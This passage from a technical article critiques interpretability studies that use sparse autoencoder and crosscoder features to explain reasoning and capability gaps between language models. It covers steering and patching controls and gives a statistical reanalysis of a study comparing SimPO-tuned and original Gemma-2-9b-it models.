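He and colleagues then checked whether the feature in this Llama model responds only to the phrase "step by step". It was also active after other requests for reasoning, such as "Solve carefully" and "Think", sometimes more strongly. They also asked the model to imitate reasoning by restating the problem in steps, using words like "First" and "Therefore" but doing no calculation, and then to give the answer directly. The feature was less active with this prompt than with an ordinary request for a direct answer.

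This well-chosen control makes it unlikely that the feature represents step-by-step formatting. However, the imitation prompt also told the model not to reason, so the feature could be responding to whether the instructions call for reasoning. That would fit its activity, which peaks early in the answer and then fades. He et al. interpret the feature as a signal for entering a reasoning mode, not a measure of whether the answer will be right. They show this control for only one feature in one model.

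Suppressing 25 features in Qwen3-4B while the model reasoned step by step reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its answers became slightly longer. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%. This could mean that the features are necessary for reasoning, or that removing 25 directions at once damages the model in general. Suppressing 25 random features of similar strength, and testing the same model on a task that needs no reasoning, would help distinguish between these explanations.

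The list of candidates also depended heavily on the prompts. He and colleagues repeated the search with GPQA and with the logic puzzles. Judging by the overlaps they report, GSM8K shared only about five of its top 25 features with GPQA and four with the puzzles, while GPQA and the puzzles shared about 11. A feature found with GPQA improved scores on both other sets, so features found with one prompt set can help on another even when the lists differ considerably.

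### When one word works as well

A feature may raise a score by changing the first word of the answer. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered Gemma-2-2b on GSM8K with one SAE feature, strongly at first and then gradually less. Accuracy rose from 5.76% to 18.88%, counting an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Adding the word "Since" to the prompt, with no steering, gave 18.43%. A larger Gemma model scored 52.16% when steered with a feature and 51.55% with the word "to" instead.

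The similar scores suggest that the feature's main effect is to start a sentence that leads into an explanation, after which the model reasons as it normally would. He et al. steered only the first token, so the same effect could explain their results. A researcher could test this by having the unsteered model continue from the first few words of each steered answer. If the scores match, the feature works through those words. If the unsteered model does worse, steering has changed something beyond those words.

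### Whether the findings conflict

Ma and colleagues tested whether a feature is active when, and only when, a text contains reasoning. Galichin and colleagues and He and colleagues mainly tested whether changing a feature changes how a model reasons. A feature for the word "wait" could fail the first test and pass the second, because writing "wait" can lead a model to go back over its work. Ma and colleagues describe this possibility.

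The studies also tested different features. Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' SAE but selected their own candidates from it, so they didn't show that any of the 46 features fails the insertion test. Many of the 46 probably would fail it, since Galichin and colleagues selected them for being active around ten particular words. Such failures would count against labels such as "reflection" but not against the steering results.

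Ma and colleagues steered with three of their candidate features in another model, Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. Its accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. They call these changes minimal in their abstract, which seems wrong for the last two. Guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, so a score of 13.6% suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. Such a score is evidence that steering damaged the model, but it is little evidence of what the feature represents.

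The two sides come closest to testing the same claim when they vary wording. He and colleagues found that their feature responds to several differently worded requests for reasoning, while Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing a passage of reasoning can stop a feature from activating. But a handful of prompts written by the researchers is a much easier test than ten rounds in which a language model tries to find exceptions, and it varies the request instead of the reasoning.

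*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature's meaning, its usefulness for control and its role in the model's computation as separate claims that need separate evidence. Comparing two models adds another claim, that a difference in the feature explains a difference in their scores.

### Which test supports which claim

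The tests in this table run from those that say least about the gap between two models to the one that says most:

| Test | What a pass supports | What would count against the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting words | The feature responds to more than a few words | The words activate it about as much as real checking does |
| Paraphrasing | The label describes the meaning of the text | Activity collapses when the wording changes but the checking remains |
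| Steering | The feature can affect the score | Random features of equal strength, or one added word, do as much |
| Removal | A model relies on the feature | The model solves just as many problems without it |
| Moving activity between models | The difference in the feature explains part of the gap | Model A's score doesn't rise with B's activity, and B's doesn't fall with A's |

Inserting words and paraphrasing take little compute because the model only has to read text. They test the feature's label, so if they fail, the researcher should change the label. The feature could still be a cause of the gap.

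Steering usually changes a feature's activity by far more than the two models differ, so a steering effect alone doesn't show that the feature explains the gap. Ma and colleagues and Galichin and colleagues both added twice the feature's maximum activity. Suppose that maximum is 10, and adding 20 makes model A solve 12 more problems out of 100. If B's activity on these problems is only 1 higher than A's, and the effect is proportional to the change in activity, the feature accounts for 12 × 1/20 = 0.6 problems. If B leads by 20 problems, that is 3% of the gap. If the feature is equally active in both models, it explains none of the gap, however well steering works.

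Steering only the stronger model also doesn't explain the gap between the two models. Galichin and colleagues raised the reasoning model's score this way, which showed that it had room to improve but not why it beats its base model.

Removing a feature tests it at its normal strength, but the researcher has to remove it from both models. Suppose model B solves 70 problems and model A solves 50. Without a feature for digits, B solves 40 and A solves 20. Both models clearly rely on the feature, but the gap is still 20. If B had fallen to 55 and A had stayed at 50, the feature would explain the gap much better. As with the hesitation features, it also matters whether removal changes accuracy or mostly output length.

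A null result from removing a feature isn't conclusive. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can look dispensable even though the model normally uses it, because the model may have a second route to the same answer. Removing related features together would help detect such redundancy.

### Moving activity from one model to the other

Cross-model activation patching copies activity from one model into the other while it runs. Prakash and colleagues (2024) used it to study entity tracking, the ability to keep track of things and their properties over the course of a text. To use it on a single feature, the researcher lets model A write an answer while model B reads the same text. At each token she replaces A's activity on the feature with B's:

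new h_A = h_A + (f_B − f_A) × d

Here h_A is A's activation, f_A and f_B are the feature's activity in A and B, and d is the feature's direction in an SAE that works for both models. The formula changes only this feature and keeps the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this kind of edit because replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction would mix the feature's effect with that of the reconstruction errors.

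It makes sense to copy B's entire activation first, to see how much any change at that layer can achieve. Suppose A solves 50 problems, B solves 70, and A solves 64 with B's whole activation at one layer. The copy then closes 14 of the 20 problems between them, or 70% of the gap. If copying only the checking feature brings A to 55, it closes 25% of the gap. If copying random features brings A to 51, they close 5%, which leaves about 20% for the checking feature itself. If the whole activation had made no difference, there would be little reason to test single features at that layer.

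The researcher should also copy A's activity into B and see whether B's score falls. The two tests can give different results because A's later layers may never have learned to use the feature. Copying B's activity into A then does nothing, even though B depends on the feature. This is especially likely when only B has the feature. In that case, a crosscoder provides no direction for it in A, so the researcher has to use B's. If the models have different architectures, she also needs a translation map like the one behind the exclusivity score, and a bad map would make the feature appear to have no effect.

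Even a successful transfer doesn't prove that the model normally uses the transferred feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which a toy case can illustrate. Suppose the first entry of a two-entry activation tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is always zero in normal use. One run gives (4, 0) and another gives (0, 0). A researcher takes the part of the first activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 and copies it into the second run, which turns (0, 0) into (2, 2). The output changes because the second entry is now 2, which never happens when the model runs by itself. The researcher could mistake the diagonal for the direction that the model uses for the concept.

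To guard against this, the researcher can check that the patched activations resemble natural ones and that the direction also affects the output in unpatched runs. Removing the direction's activity helps, but in the toy case, removing the diagonal part of (4, 0) leaves (2, −2), which also disturbs the output. She should instead replace the activity with a value from another natural run and look at each entry's effect separately. This is harder with thousands of entries, but she can at least compare the feature with the parts of its direction that are normally active.

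Several features may also explain the gap together even if none does alone, as one would expect from the theorem if the capability is spread over many directions. The researcher can copy the top 20 features as a group and compare the result with copying groups of 20 random features that are active on the same problems. If the top group closes half the gap and the random groups close almost none, the top 20 include part of the cause, even if she can't tell which feature is responsible.

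The wording tests and the transfer can also disagree about a single feature. Suppose the checking feature responds to almost any "wait", but copying it from B to A closes a quarter of the gap, much more than copying random features does. Then the label "checking a result" is wrong, but there is good evidence that the feature causes part of the gap. The next step is to find out what the model does after a "wait" that helps it solve more problems.

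## A published example with two Gemma models

At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, Boughorbel and colleagues presented a study that starts with a gap in scores and ends with a conclusion about capabilities. Extra training with a method called SimPO had raised the leaderboard score of Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters. SimPO trains a model to give the better of two answers a higher average log probability per token than the worse one, by a set margin. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) applied the method to answers that Gemma-2-9b-it had written itself, and used a reward model, which scores answers in place of people, to determine which were better.

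### The gap in scores

On the leaderboard, LMArena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes give each model an Elo score, as in chess. The SimPO version scored 1,228 and the original 1,208. On the usual scale, a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of direct comparisons.

Voters may reward length and layout, so the leaderboard also publishes scores with style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. The ordinary scores come from a regression that estimates a strength s for each model, and style control adds four terms:

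P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first z is the difference in length between the two answers, which Li and colleagues divide by the answers' combined length. A gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The other z's are the differences in headers, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates the weights γ and the strengths from the votes. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect of the four.

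The SimPO version's lead over the original, in Elo points, depends on the kind of prompt:

| Prompts | Lead | Lead with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +20 | +15 |
| Chinese | +40 | +27 |
| Creative writing | +33 | +26 |
| Coding | +19 | +6 |
| Instruction following | +12 | +8 |
| Mathematics | +10 | −12 |

Style control removes most or all of the SimPO model's lead in coding and mathematics, which is consistent with the suspicion that SimPO mainly improved how the answers look. Overall, though, three quarters of the lead remains.

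Even the direction of the mathematics result is uncertain. In another version of the paper, Boughorbel and colleagues list style-corrected leads of 11 points for mathematics and 19 overall. Neither version gives margins of error. Style control can also correct too much because, as Li and colleagues warn, length may be correlated with quality, for example when the answer to a reasoning question includes its working.

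Benchmarks with fixed answers show almost no change. Meng and colleagues report that accuracy went from 87.4% to 88.0% on GSM8K and from 72.7% to 72.2% on MMLU. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares open-ended answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, and the answers were about 17% longer. Before examining features, we therefore know that the main difference to explain is why people and judge models prefer the SimPO version's answers. The preference could come from a real skill, such as following instructions more closely, but there is no clear gap in mathematics or general knowledge.

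### A null result and a second design

Boughorbel and colleagues first compared the two models directly by training a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 features on layer 20 activations from 200 million tokens of general web pages and chat logs. No feature was clearly exclusive to one model. A feature's shorter decoder vector was usually at least 60% as long as its longer one, far above the 20% cutoff that Minder and colleagues use.

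They offer two reasons for this result. SimPO came after instruction tuning, so it may have changed surface preferences in the model's writing without creating new internal representations. BatchTopK also keeps only causally distinct features, so it may miss subtle shifts. The first reason fits the flat scores on GSM8K and MMLU. A crosscoder's bias towards shared features could also have hidden a few exclusive ones, and decoder norms can't show whether a shared feature is more active in one model.

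Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model with the base model both descend from, instead of with each other. They trained one crosscoder on the original and the base model, and another on the SimPO version and the base model. Filtering by latent scaling left 113 features that were in the original but not the base model, and 92 that were in the SimPO version but not the base model. Claude 3 Opus labelled each feature from the documents that activated it most. They used another prompt to sort the labels into 30 capability categories, which form seven larger classes, and then compared the share of each model's features in each category.

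The new design instead shows what each tuned model has that the base model lacks. Most of that probably comes from the instruction tuning that both tuned models share, so finding the effect of SimPO means comparing two long, similar lists.

### Where "capability" came in

None of these steps used prompts on which one model does better than the other, and the word "capability" appeared only in the labels. The activations and the documents used for labelling both came from the crosscoders' training text, so neither model had to solve anything.

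Claude was prompted to identify the "feature of language or content" that each feature detects, but many of the category names describe abilities. A feature that is active on requests for stories could be placed under "Creative Generation", which the taxonomy defines as producing narratives, even though the documents show only that the feature responds to such requests. Similarly, a feature under "Sexual Content Filtering" might help the model either refuse a request or write what the user asked for.

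Boughorbel and colleagues first tried linguistic categories, such as morphology and syntax, but rejected them as too narrow to describe capability-specific patterns. They then derived the final taxonomy from the SimPO version's features, so it may fit the original model's features less well.

None of the 30 categories is for mathematics, but under the heading "Code Generation & Math", Boughorbel and colleagues report a 17.4% decrease in technical capabilities and say that the leaderboard scores reflect it. The figure is for a class called "Specialized Capabilities", which also includes role-play, business emails, creative writing and the model's descriptions of itself. One of the SimPO version's largest leaderboard gains was in creative writing.

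### From percentages to counts

The main results include increases of 151.7% for instruction following and 43.8% for linguistic capabilities, and a decrease of 68.5% for hallucination management. These are relative changes in each category's share of a model's feature list. For example, instruction-following features make up 1.79% of the original's list and 4.49% of the SimPO version's, about 2.5 times as much.

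The paper gives no counts for the categories, but simple arithmetic recovers them. The smallest share for the SimPO version is 1.12%, which is one feature in 89. One in 88 would be 1.14%, and one in 90 would be 1.11%. For the original, all the shares are whole numbers of features out of 112. The detailed results in the appendix fit these totals too. Both totals are slightly below the 92 and 113 features that Boughorbel and colleagues identified, so a few features apparently dropped out before the count. The counts in this table are therefore arithmetic, not published figures:

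| Category or class | Original | SimPO version | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Linguistic capabilities (class) | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation (class) | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Information processing (class) | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Specialised capabilities (class) | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |

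The increases for linguistic capabilities and safety each amount to one feature. The SimPO version has three fewer information processing features, but the change for that class is still positive because the version's whole list is shorter. Boughorbel and colleagues attribute the better scores in English, German and Chinese to the linguistic increase, but one feature is weak evidence for that explanation. They also note that scores fell in Japanese and Korean, and suggest that the crosscoders' training text may have contained too little of those languages.

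Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce the instruction-following result. There are six such features among 201. If they were distributed at random, the probability that exactly k of them would be on the SimPO version's list is

P(k) = C(89, k) × C(112, 6 − k) / C(201, 6),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. P(4) is about 0.18. Adding the probabilities of the less likely outcomes (0, 1, 5 and 6) gives a p-value of about 0.41, so chance would produce a split at least this unlikely about two times in five. The same test on the hallucination features gives about 0.39. Neither figure allows for the fact that these are among the most extreme of 30 categories.

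A chi-squared test across all seven classes gives a p-value of about 0.90, so the two lists differ no more than two random samples from one distribution typically would. Both tests assume that the features are independent. If several features describe the same concept, the evidence for a difference is even weaker.

The leaderboard doesn't support the instruction-following result either. This category had one of the largest increases in its share of features, but the lead in it was only 12 points, smaller than the overall lead.

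### Counting features from two dictionaries

A count can also vary between SAEs trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data with different random seeds. In one case, SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active features, depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

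*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests why counts might vary. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but some hardly ever did. These unstable features lay mostly in a smaller region of the activation space that did reappear from seed to seed. The SAEs seemed to divide this same region into different features. A crosscoder might likewise use two features for instruction following after one training run and four after another, with no change in the model.

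This is an inference from SAEs to crosscoders, but changing the seed also changed which exclusive features appeared in the Llama and Qwen crosscoders. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features contributed little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, so keeping only the features that recur across seeds should lose little of importance.

The null result from the direct comparison is another reason to doubt the differences in counts. If SimPO had removed three of the original's four hallucination features, the direct crosscoder should have shown them as exclusive to the original, but it showed none. SimPO might only have weakened them, which would be a much smaller change. A weaker feature stands out less from the base model, so it could miss the cutoff for exclusivity in the SimPO version even though it passed in the original.

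The appendix repeats the second design with a version of Gemma-2-9b-it trained with DPO, an older preference-training method. The class shares for this version are consistent with a list of 109 features, 20 of them for managing the interaction with the user. The original has 16 such features and the SimPO version has 11. Boughorbel and colleagues take the contrast between DPO and SimPO as a sign that the approach works for other kinds of training. However, a chi-squared test on the class counts for these two versions gives a p-value of about 0.57, so the contrast could easily be due to chance. The two versions also have nearly the same scores on GSM8K (88.5% and 88.0%), MMLU (72.2% for both) and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests (58.9% and 59.1%).

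### What the study supports

In the direct comparison, this crosscoder found no features at layer 20 that clearly belong to only one of the two models. This makes it more likely that SimPO changed how the model uses features it already had.

The second design also supports the modest conclusion that each tuned model has roughly 100 features that its base model largely lacks. Many have labels that make sense for a chatbot, such as recognising types of request, moderating content and describing itself. Minder and colleagues found chat-specific features for refusals and personal questions in a smaller Gemma model, so the overall pattern is believable even if individual labels are wrong.

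Boughorbel and colleagues had good reasons for the search itself. They had first trained probes on about 100 datasets, using models with around a billion parameters. Even these small models did well on many of the datasets, which made it hard to see meaningful differences. Unlike probes, a crosscoder also doesn't require a researcher to know what she is looking for. The researchers reported the failed comparison and released their crosscoders and data, so others can check the lists.

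The paper lists two limitations. It covers only two pairs of models, and its analysis "cannot definitively establish causal relationships" between the features and performance. The second limitation is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which presents the method as "attributing performance gaps to concrete mechanistic capabilities". The labels provide hypotheses about such capabilities, but the study doesn't test them.

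### Measurements that would test the capability claims

To test instruction following directly, a researcher could give both models several hundred prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "answer in exactly three sentences", and compare how often they comply. To test hallucination, she could ask about invented people and places and count how often each model makes up an answer. If the models did equally well, the features would have no capability gap to explain, whatever their labels.

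If there was a gap, she would need to know which features differ. The features aren't numbered the same way in the two crosscoders, but she could match them by the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors for the tuned models. If two of the SimPO version's four instruction-following features matched the original's two, the other two would be the candidates. She could also retrain the crosscoder on the original and the base model with several new seeds. If the number of instruction-following features varied between two and four from run to run, that variation could explain the published difference without any effect from SimPO.

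Next, she would measure the remaining candidates in both models on the prompts with checkable instructions, using the same text for both. To test whether they cause the gap in compliance, she would then remove them from the SimPO version and copy their activity into the original, doing the same with random features as a baseline.

To study mathematics, she would do better to choose another pair of models. Meng and colleagues also applied SimPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a large drop in accuracy at one learning rate, the setting for how far each training step changes the model:

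| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, lower learning rate | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, higher learning rate | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Judges preferred both SimPO versions to the original, but only the one trained at the higher learning rate became much worse at mathematics. Features that change in both versions probably have more to do with what judges like, while features that change only at the higher rate may explain the loss. The higher rate also changes the model more overall, so she would still have to test whether restoring those features recovers any of the 21 points lost on GSM8K.
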